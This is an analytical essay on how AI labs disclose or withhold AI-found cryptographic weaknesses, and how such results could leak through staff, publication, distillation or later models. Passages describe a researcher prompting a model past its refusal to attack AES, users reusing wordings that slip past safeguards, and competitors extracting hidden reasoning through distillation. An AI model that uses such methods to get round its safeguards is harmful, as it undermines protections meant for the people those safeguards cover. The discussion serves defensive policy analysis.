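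These pressures are weaker when publication would do obvious harm. A proof of a famous theorem brings credit and hurts nobody. A working attack on a common cipher would also bring credit, but a company that published it could expect lawsuits and anger from the government and from customers whose data it had exposed. In November 2026 Anthropic had one cryptographic result that it planned to publish and another that it wanted to keep secret. Outsiders learned something about both within two weeks, and many confused them.

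### The lattice result

According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic shared draft papers with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Unreleased Claude models had found a new quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on such problems being hard.

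Nine days later Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog, citing several reliable sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic or both were almost certainly holding back cryptographic "bombshells". On 28 November the Guardian reported that such discoveries might undermine the security of banks and governments within months, according to the Israeli news site ynet. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy had told the BBC that nobody was talking about the problem underlying electronic secrecy. He said some people wondered whether the labs had already solved it and were keeping quiet because the consequences would be so large.

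Some of the rumours were accurate. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'* reports that Charles Guillemet, technology chief of the cryptocurrency firm Ledger, had heard about three possible breakthroughs. They concerned factoring large numbers, elliptic curves, and Ring-LWE, a lattice problem used in post-quantum encryption. Anthropic's paper turned out to cover versions of Ring-LWE, so its subject was circulating within two weeks of the briefings.

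Early on 29 November Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, and some readers took it to mean Anthropic was about to announce a major finding, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Weis replied that the group was independent and that he hadn't meant to announce anything.

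The title of the main paper got out the same weekend. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, explains that Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had been at one of the briefings, posted a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that can't be turned back into the text, but anyone who guesses the text correctly can confirm the guess. Hoskinson wanted to be able to prove later that he had known the title, without revealing it at the time. Adding a random string to the title before hashing it would have made guessing hopeless, but he hadn't done that. Michael DeBono, another user of the site, had two AI models generate plausible titles until one matched.

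That was at about 7 a.m. on 30 November, eleven hours before Anthropic published. A specialist could learn from the title the type of computer, the family of lattices and roughly how the running time grows. Aaronson could tell his readers which encryption problems were affected, but not how the algorithm worked. A few years ago a fingerprint of such a long technical title might have been safe, because few people would have had the patience to try every plausible wording.

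Anthropic then released four papers, one of which gives the full method. The algorithm beats earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. The review group estimated that breaking today's encryption with it would take at least 10^301 quantum operations. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, a slower alternative.

University of Melbourne professor Toby Murray said there was "little reason to keep it secret for so long", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. Aaronson didn't understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper as soon as the rumours started. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused needless panic online and in boardrooms, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

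They have a good case. Two weeks is not long for outside experts to check a difficult paper, but once the rumours were frightening people, the secrecy probably did more harm than good. Publishing also has a risk, however. The review group thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack, and Aaronson notes that researchers very often make impractical algorithms faster. Anthropic tested whether it could extend the method into a practical threat and found that it couldn't, but someone else still could with a later model.

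### The weaknesses OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret

Murray and many others assumed that the lattice papers explained the rumours. But OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found other weaknesses, in encryption already in use, and reported them to the US government.

Before the rumours began, the NSA asked both companies to pause this kind of research or confine it to small, defined teams that worked closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. The New York Times described it as a request to suspend the research, which is quite different from restricting it to small teams. The NSA didn't immediately respond when the news agency AFP asked about the request.

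The NSA was the first to confirm publicly that something existed, in its 2 December advisory to operators of national security systems. The advisory named neither the companies nor the affected encryption. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA and two other US government bodies said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

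That night eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Apple, urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, which also signed, went further. He wrote that someone had briefed Cloudflare and that he couldn't give all the details yet, and he warned people about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", as quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

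Prince may not have meant to identify the weak systems. RSA and elliptic curves are the main systems that post-quantum standards replace, so someone recommending those standards might name both even if only one had a new weakness. But according to Zvi, Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Outsiders can learn from such announcements even when the companies don't explain them.

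Others tried to work out what the mathematical result was. In *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP*, orthonormal (2026) called the advisory "pretty strong" evidence that AI had shown that factoring or elliptic curve problems can be solved efficiently, at least in theory. In a comment, orthonormal also raised the more radical possibility that ordinary computers can efficiently do everything quantum computers can (P = BQP). Two days later the investor Martin Shkreli claimed, as a prank, that somebody had proved this. Mark Chen of OpenAI flatly denied it.

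Denials like Chen's are useful to an attacker. If a company denies each false rumour and says nothing about the true one, its silence reveals which one is true. Governments avoid this by refusing to comment on any rumour, but a company trying to calm its customers may find that policy hard to stick to.

On 3 December The Register reported that British officials had also confirmed the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was new and valid but there was no immediate danger.

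On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that they had found the weaknesses. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and didn't affect the US post-quantum standards. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The dates would help a rival judge which generation of models could find the weaknesses.

The companies didn't name the affected systems either, but their advice narrows the possibilities. They recommend post-quantum standards because these rest on different mathematics. Those standards replace public-key systems, so the weaknesses are presumably in public-key systems now in use. It would be hard to give users helpful advice without revealing that much.

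| Date in 2026 | Published lattice result | Weaknesses kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | Anthropic briefs cryptographers and the US government, but nothing is public | US government told on an undisclosed date |
| 25 to 28 November | Existence and subject circulate as rumours | Existence circulates as a rumour |
| 30 November, morning | Exact title | No change |
| 30 November, evening | Full method | No change |
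| 2 December | | NSA confirms existence, and Cloudflare's chief says his company was briefed |
| 3 December | | Britain confirms existence |
| 5 December | | Finders named, and the subject narrowed to encryption outside the post-quantum standards |

The finders were named three days after the first official confirmation. Nobody is known to have published either company's method. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the story had been public for less than two weeks.

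According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), AFP took the joint statement, which appealed to Goldwasser's argument, to mean that the companies were still running encryption tests. The companies therefore seem to have accepted the government's advice about what to disclose, but not its reported wish that they stop looking for weaknesses.

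### The attacks on HAWK and reduced AES

Anthropic had already published, in far more detail, two attacks that its Mythos Preview model found. The company's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (July 2026) describes how the model attacked HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was considering, and a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that experts had missed in two years of review. For the smallest version of the scheme, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but would need keys twice as long to provide the security their designers had promised. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

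AES scrambles its input in ten rounds. The attack works on a seven-round version and is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack. It still requires the attacker to get 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice encrypted, which is far more than is possible. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thought the two results differed greatly in quality, but in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) he also stressed that HAWK was only a proposal that nobody had adopted.

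Anthropic says that before publishing its findings, it told HAWK's designers about them in June, asked academics to confirm them, and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. This is how disclosure should work when there are no users to protect. HAWK's designers later withdrew the scheme, according to The Block.

Anthropic did not set out a rule for deciding which attacks it would refuse to publish. It asked what researchers should do if a model broke a system in real use, and said the answer would need input from academia, government and industry. By early December it had such a finding and was working out the answer with the NSA.

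Anthropic also released the model's reasoning from the session that produced the key AES idea, along with some of the prompts. The model at first refused to try, on the grounds that progress was impossible. A researcher got it to continue by telling it, in a few misspelt messages, to aim for something worth publishing. The person who supervised the work on HAWK was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Neither attack endangers anyone, but a reader with a strong model can learn from Anthropic's account that persistence helps in finding such attacks, and roughly how much it costs.

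That information also helps defenders, and outsiders might have discovered it themselves in a few months. Still, someone deciding whether a result is safe to publish should consider the search method separately from the finding.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

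About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The check shows only that a proof is correct, so a dangerous theorem about factoring would pass as easily as a harmless one about triangles. It's unclear whether anyone at OpenAI also screened the manuscripts for possible misuse.

Most pure mathematics is harmless, so a quick review by subject might be enough. But a small error rate matters more in a large batch. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 200 manuscripts contains something useful to an attacker, and that reviewers miss a tenth of those. Each manuscript then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being dangerous and passing review. The chance that at least one of 722 dangerous manuscripts passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁷²², or about 30 per cent. A company that publishes one result at a time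 can have an expert spend a month on it. At Anthropic, two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the attack on AES was correct. At that pace, two people would need about 60 years for 722 manuscripts.

The companies also have commercial reasons to hurry. In its post about HAWK, Anthropic listed mathematical results that it, Google and OpenAI had announced in the preceding months. A striking result loses much of its publicity value if a competitor announces it first. Reviewing a result for misuse takes time and may bring the company no visible benefit.

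### The PHP flaws

People who find a software flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public once a fix is ready. In October 2026 that process partly failed for PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Security researchers had found two critical flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The researchers were outside the AI companies, so the case is evidence about the disclosure process rather than about a developer's ability to keep a secret.

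Word of the flaws leaked before PHP's maintainers released the fixes on 21 October. Many people feared that attackers with AI would find and use them before websites could update. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The early leak therefore seems to have caused disruption, but it is not known to have caused a disaster.

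Website owners could protect themselves within days by installing the fix or taking a site offline. Nobody expected the method to stay secret for long, because an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the code before and after the fix. A leak at the same stage of replacing a cipher would come years before the replacement was complete, and few organisations could limit access to everything that uses the cipher in the meantime.

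### The unilateralist's curse

Before the fixes came out, the PHP secret was safe only while everyone who knew it kept quiet. The same problem arises whenever several people or organisations hold a result and any of them can reveal it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called it the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

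Suppose several parties hold a method, and revealing it would do more harm than good. Each tries to judge this but may get it wrong. Most correctly decide to stay silent, but one overestimates the benefit and publishes, so the others' silence no longer keeps the method secret. The outcome depends on the holder most inclined to reveal, who is also likely to have made the biggest mistake. This can happen even if no one is selfish or malicious.

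The arithmetic is the same as for compromised staff. If five holders each independently have a 10 per cent chance of revealing the method, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent.

| Holders who could reveal the method | Chance that at least one does, at 2% each | At 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 19% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% |

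If the same five agree that nobody will speak unless at least three of them favour it, the chance of reaching that threshold is 0.9 per cent. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a similar approach, in which holders talk to one another before they act or defer to what the group as a whole would decide. OpenAI and Anthropic did this to some extent when they consulted the US government about what to disclose and when.

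Independence is again a doubtful assumption. Holders who share evidence and advisers will tend to agree, which brings the figure down from 41 per cent towards 10. But competition may raise it, because a company that suspects a competitor is about to announce has less reason to wait.

OpenAI, Anthropic, the US and British governments, and Cloudflare are known to have had at least some information about the secret weaknesses. All five publicly confirmed within four days that something existed. This is not a clean example of the curse, because they didn't all decide independently and the US government spoke first on purpose. But it suggests how quickly a result's existence can become public once a developer starts warning people. Probably not all five know the method, since a company can replace its encryption without learning how the attack works.

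Any employee or adviser who knows the method could reveal it, so it's also misleading to count an organisation as one holder. One of the many cryptographers at the briefings leaked the lattice paper's title in a post that he believed revealed nothing. A developer gets a much better review of a result from 20 outside experts than from two, but even if each has only a 2 per cent chance of giving the method away, the chance that at least one of them does is 33 per cent.

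Agreements work only among holders who know about each other. OpenAI and Anthropic made their discoveries separately, and a third developer, perhaps in another country, could do the same without joining the consultation.

### The case for speaking early

The curse can also work against openness. If any one of five holders can block a warning that people need, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly doing so, someone will wrongly block it 41 per cent of the time. Intelligence agencies are the obvious worry, because they may want to exploit a weakness themselves. In this case the NSA issued the warning, which counts in favour of having involved it.

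Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. The world is in the middle of replacing its public-key encryption, so designers can still reject schemes that fail. A flaw discovered after organisations have finished the move would force them to start another one. This is a reason to search for flaws and publish them early, at least for schemes that few people use yet.

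Publication also lets other researchers check results. Anthropic expects that human researchers may become the bottleneck as models produce findings faster than anyone can validate them. If a developer keeps a result secret and it is wrong, it may frighten governments into an expensive response to a weakness that doesn't exist. The developer may also underestimate a correct result, because few people have looked for improvements.

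Partial secrecy can mislead people. When only the title of the lattice paper was public, the investor Nic Carter concluded that organisations would move away from lattice-based schemes. Once the review group could comment on the full result, it advised the opposite, saying that delaying the transition would leave people relying on older systems that a quantum computer could break with far less effort (quoted by Zvi). Some of those older systems apparently also contain the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping secret. Anyone who paused their move to ML-KEM because of the leaked title would have kept using the more vulnerable encryption.

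The news site Axios described the companies' problem as how to warn the public without causing panic or helping attackers, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*. A warning that names the affected systems and sets a deadline, but leaves out the method, solves much of this problem. The NSA told operators to list where they use public-key encryption, demand post-quantum protection in anything they buy, and plan to replace hardware that can't be updated, all of which they can do without knowing how to break the encryption.

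Such a warning still prompts rivals to search for the result, but it is worth giving when defenders can use the time better than attackers can. That is more likely for a bank that can switch encryption in a year than for a satellite or power station with encryption built into its hardware.

Designers, however, often do need the method, as the designers of HAWK did. A developer that asks a model to attack candidate standards can plan to publish almost everything it finds. If it asks the model to attack a cipher already in wide use, it will have to warn people about any serious weakness, so it should expect the weakness's existence to become public within months. It should also be ready to keep the method secret for years after that.

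## Whether results leave inside later models

A developer that wants to keep an attack on a cipher secret until 2030 will release many new models before then, and any of them might reveal the attack even if nobody steals it or decides to publish it.

A model's weights don't change while it works on a problem. After it finds a weakness, the method exists only in the records of that session, but the weights still hold the ability that led to the discovery. A later model can learn the method by training on those records, or a model with the same ability can rediscover it.

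| Path | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Training data | The developer trains a later model on the result or on records that contain it, and a user gets the model to repeat it |
| Rediscovery | The developer releases a model that can find the result, and a user asks the right question and gets past the safeguards |
| Distillation by a competitor | The competitor trains its model on answers that contain the result, or that teach the model enough skill to find it |
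| Open-weight release | A competitor whose model has gained the result or the skill publishes the weights |

### Research records as training data

A record of a model solving a hard problem is attractive training material because it shows a long stretch of skilled work that ended in a correct answer. Unless someone marks the record as secret, the developer may train its next model on it, along with thousands of other records.

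One copy of a text usually isn't enough for a model to memorise it. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) hid email addresses and phone numbers in the data for *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. They gave the model the words just before a hidden value and checked whether it produced the value. In one test on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, they used the same 50 values at every frequency.

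| Copies in the fine-tuning data | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values recovered | 0% | 36% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

Other models needed more copies. In the main experiment, Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none of the values after ten copies and 62 per cent after 50. All the models had only about one or two billion parameters, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to a frontier model.

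The amount of other training text also affects how much a model remembers. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted up to 256 times. The same number of copies left a weaker trace in models trained on more text, and larger models needed fewer copies to remember a text. A model given the insertions only in the first quarter of its training had forgotten them by the end, while one given them only in the last quarter remembered more than one given them throughout.

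The main danger is therefore that results are used late in training. A model will probably retain little from a stray copy among trillions of tokens of web text, but developers tend to add their best material near the end of training, in much smaller datasets.

The records may also repeat a result far more often than a customer database repeats a phone number. If a model makes 1,000 attempts on a cipher, dozens of them may describe the same idea in different words. A later model can learn the idea even when the wording varies. Wei and colleagues trained some models on paraphrases of a biography instead of exact copies, and the models could still answer questions about the person.

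A model also has enough space to store a result. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates from experiments on small models that each parameter can store about 3.6 bits, so half a page of text would take up about 2,200 parameters. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store only 3.6 gigabytes, about 0.05 per cent of the 7 terabytes of text that the paper gives as the training data for a recent model of that size. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports other estimates, ranging from 0.1 to 10 per cent of training sequences, but cautions that there is no single answer.

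A memorised result hasn't escaped until someone gets it out of the model. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared how likely models were to produce passages from their training data and similar passages from outside it. They showed that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised some passages from books even though its chance of producing them was close to 10⁻²¹ or lower. At 10⁻²¹, a user would need about a billion trillion attempts on average to see the passage once.

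At the other extreme, in *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got the commercial model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. However, most of their experiments recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book, and a guarded result is much less widely copied than Harry Potter.

These studies mostly measure whether models reproduce exact wording, which an attacker may not need. A model that recalls only the central idea of an attack may be able to work out the rest, so the figures could understate the risk for a short piece of mathematics. The figures are a better guide for a long program or a genetic sequence, where the details matter more and are harder to reconstruct.

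Developers can limit what a model memorises through *differentially private* training, which adds noise so that no single example has much influence. Noor and colleagues made 9,600 attempts to recover hidden values from models they had trained this way, and all failed. But the models also learned less of what they were meant to. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a Llama model's accuracy fell from 79 to 47 per cent. The protection also weakens when many examples repeat the same idea, as they do in research records. Leaving the records out of training is safer and sacrifices less of what the model learns.

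### What passes through unrelated text

Developers also train models on other models' answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that they routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. If the large model had trained on a secret, the developer might hope to keep it out of the smaller model by deleting every answer that mentions it.

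Subliminal learning casts some doubt on that. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained more than numbers and separators, then trained a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named cats.

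However, a method for breaking a cipher is exact information, unlike a trait such as a love of cats. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether exact information can pass this way. The researchers trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of an arbitrary function, a tiny neural network with random settings that turned four numbers into four others. The teacher then wrote ordinary text, and the researchers removed all digits and any words connected with the task before training a student on it. The teacher's predictions explained 92 per cent of the variation in the function's output, compared with 38 per cent for the student's and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula.

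Even this partial transfer depended on unusual access to the teacher, because the student learned from its probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens at each step. A student trained on the text alone learned to answer with four numbers, but those numbers explained none of the variation. A skill transferred more easily when the student already partly had it. Training on ordinary text from a teacher that was good at counting letters raised a student's accuracy at that task from 27 to 60 per cent.

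Other experiments suggest the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on. It also largely disappeared when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher with a preference for emerald could make a student favour green more than emerald. A general leaning towards one kind of mathematics might survive such imprecise transfer and help a later search, but the steps of a particular attack probably wouldn't.

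Subliminal learning is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits also passed between different base models, provided the training questions varied widely. Still, the effect matters more when a developer distills its own model, with the same base model and all the output probabilities, than when a competitor distills it from text alone. The developer can avoid most of the problem by never training the teacher on the secret.

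### Asking the released model again

A model that has never trained on the records may still find the same result. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether any model already on sale can find the cryptographic weaknesses that their unreleased models found.

A developer could test this before a release by giving the new model the same target many times and counting its successes. The test would have to be very large to be reassuring. If the model failed 10,000 times in a row, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on its true success rate would still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an outsider who also paid for 10,000 runs would have a 95 per cent chance of finding the weakness. Each success in the test would also create another record for the developer to guard.

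Refusals increase the number of runs an outsider needs. Suppose a model would succeed once in 1,000 runs and its safeguards independently block 99 per cent of runs. The success rate falls to 1 in 100,000, and the outsider needs 100,000 runs instead of 1,000 for a 63 per cent chance of success. But assuming independence overstates the protection, because a user who finds one wording that the safeguards allow can probably reuse it, and then the search takes few more runs than it would without safeguards.

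Mathematics is also hard to police. A request for help with a virus may contain obvious warning signs, but a question about factoring numbers could come from a student, a cryptographer or a spy. Safeguards strict enough to stop the spy would also block many of the people who could help find and repair weak systems.

### Competitors that copy a model's skills

A competitor can distil a model by training its own model on the answers, without access to the original's weights or training data. In 2026 American developers and government agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale.

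Anthropic made the first of these accusations in February, against three companies. In September three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the cybersecurity agency), backed the general claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said distillation was the core of the accused companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports a further accusation by OpenAI, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes a longer report from Anthropic.

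| Accuser | Companies accused | Scale claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | Those three, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens since at least late 2024 |
| OpenAI, 30 September, according to IBTimes UK | A core group with links to Moonshot AI | Related activity across more than 15,000 users |
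| Anthropic's later report, according to Infobae | At least seven companies | Over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone from May to July |

Nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would settle the matter, according to IBTimes UK. Moonshot AI has denied building its models through distillation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. The American companies also have something to gain, since they compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic used its February statement to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The government advisory makes the general claim more credible but doesn't include the evidence outsiders would need to check the totals.

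If the figures are roughly right, the transfer of skill was large. In February, Anthropic said the companies targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. It also said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Infobae reports that Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) first targeted the hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced Fable model but gave up because the model's defences were too strong.

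None of this shows that a secret result got out. A competitor learns a particular attack only if the attack appears in the answers it collects, and a model can't supply an attack it has neither memorised nor rediscovered. But the competitor's model may become good enough to find the attack by itself. That would be independent discovery, although the developer's product would have helped.

Harmless answers can contribute to this. OpenAI warns in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that a model trained on ordinary coding help may also become better at attacking software. OpenAI especially wants to protect its models' reasoning, the working that comes before an answer, because it can contain information the answer leaves out. In OpenAI's tests, attackers recovered this reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 per cent of attempts against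 GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones.

Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards had cut the data lost to distillation by 90 to 99 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had fallen by the same proportion, 1.5 to 15 million would have remained, and the upper figure is close to the total that alarmed Anthropic in February.

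Such defences slow the copying of a broad skill, which takes a great many examples, but they do less to protect a single finding. Anthropic recognises distillation partly by its huge volume and repetitive questions, whereas someone who wants one attack may need only one good answer. The developer then has to rely on the model refusing to help or being unable to find the attack.

### When the copy has open weights

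Some of the accused companies publish their models' weights. After that, nobody can recall the model or ensure that it refuses requests to use the copied skills. Anthropic warned in February that publishing the weights would spread copied abilities beyond any one government's control.

A specific result could also spread in this way, but any of three steps could fail. The first model has to supply the result, the competitor has to collect that answer among millions, and the new model has to memorise it well enough to repeat it. Skill spreads more easily because the new model can learn some of it from every useful answer. The student models in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues all performed worse than their teachers, but a user can make up for a weaker model with more attempts. The best open-weight models are only months behind, so the ability to rediscover a result is likely to spread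 widely even if the result itself never passes from one model to another.

### Why filtering doesn't prevent rediscovery

Filtering training data can keep a model from learning facts it would otherwise pick up. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They first searched every document for suspicious terms. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two such terms, about 8 per cent of the main training data. For the last stage of training, a milder version used a small AI model to select which of those documents to remove.

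The researchers tested the models' dangerous biological knowledge indirectly, with fairly harmless questions. On the harder version of the test, which didn't show the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training over ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training.

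Filtered models could still use the information they were missing when a passage in the prompt supplied it. A spy with an incomplete account of an attack could likewise paste it into a filtered model's prompt and ask for help with the rest.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. A secret attack on a cipher fits the first description, since only a few records contain it. Deleting those records should keep a later model from reciting the attack.

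But the model that found the attack hadn't read those records either. It used public mathematics and its own ability. If the records are deleted, the next model will be in the same position, probably with more ability. To make rediscovery unlikely, the developer would have to remove much of the underlying mathematics or weaken the model's reasoning, and customers pay for a model that has both mathematical knowledge and strong reasoning.

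Filtering therefore matters most for results that were hard to find. If the first model needed months of computing and expert guidance, a later model trained on the records could save an attacker nearly all of that work. Deleting the records makes little difference when a single prompt was enough to produce the result.

A filter can also miss things. It can't catch a dangerous result that nobody has recognised, and it needs a description of what to remove, which may reveal part of the secret to the people who run the filter. Removing exact copies isn't enough, because models can complete some texts word for word without having seen that exact wording. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites this finding and tries to replicate it.

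Developers disclose little about how they filter training data. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material in an open-weight model (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). Those filters cover known subjects in outside text. A company also needs a filter for its own discoveries, and the simplest is to keep all research records out of training until someone has reviewed them.

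### Delaying release

Of these measures, only holding a model back denies outsiders both the result and the ability to find it, provided nobody steals the weights. A delay of a few months could protect OpenAI's and Anthropic's own systems, but government agencies need years, and no developer could hold back its best models that long without giving up most of its business.

The delay also stops helping once a competitor releases a model that can find the same weakness. A developer can get more from a short delay by giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But the contractors who got into that model might have had time to find a weakness if finding it took only a few prompts.

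## Combining the routes into one probability

Anyone deciding whether to ask an AI for a result needs to know the chance that the result gets out by at least one route. Withholding a model doesn't rule out theft of the result, and a developer that prevents all theft can still publish the result itself.

The simplest method is to add up the escape rates. Suppose each route has a constant rate *r* and works independently of the others. The chance that the result has escaped by time *T* is then

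1 − exp(−*T* × (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄))

where exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

If the monthly rates of escape were 2 per cent through staff, 2 per cent through intrusion, 3 per cent through publication and 1 per cent through later models (all invented figures), the total rate would be 8 per cent a month. The chance of escape would then be 21 per cent within three months and 62 per cent within twelve. Multiplying 8 per cent by twelve gives 96 per cent, which is too high because it counts repeat escapes of a result that has already escaped.

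Changing one rate at a time shows how much each matters to the twelve-month figure of 62 per cent.

| Route | Invented monthly rate | Chance after 12 months if the rate falls to zero | If the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 3% | 45% | 73% |
| Staff | 2% | 51% | 70% |
| Intrusion | 2% | 51% | 70% |
| Later models | 1% | 57% | 66% |

Publication matters most here only because its invented rate is the highest. At these rates, a developer that never published would still have a 45 per cent chance of losing the result within a year. When several routes are about equally likely, closing one helps less than people might expect.

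### How the staff rate grows with the number of people

The best-known formula for how long a group can keep a secret comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) asked whether thousands of people could hide something like a faked moon landing. He assumed that each of *N* people has a chance *p* of revealing the secret in any year, on purpose or by accident. The group's yearly rate is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and the chance that the secret is out after *t* years is *L* = 1 − exp(−*t*φ). He leaves out discovery by outsiders, so φ corresponds to the staff rate alone.

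Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders exposed: the NSA's PRISM internet surveillance programme, bad forensic science at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin became available. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for the lowest *p* consistent with that assumption.

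| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Lowest *p*, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

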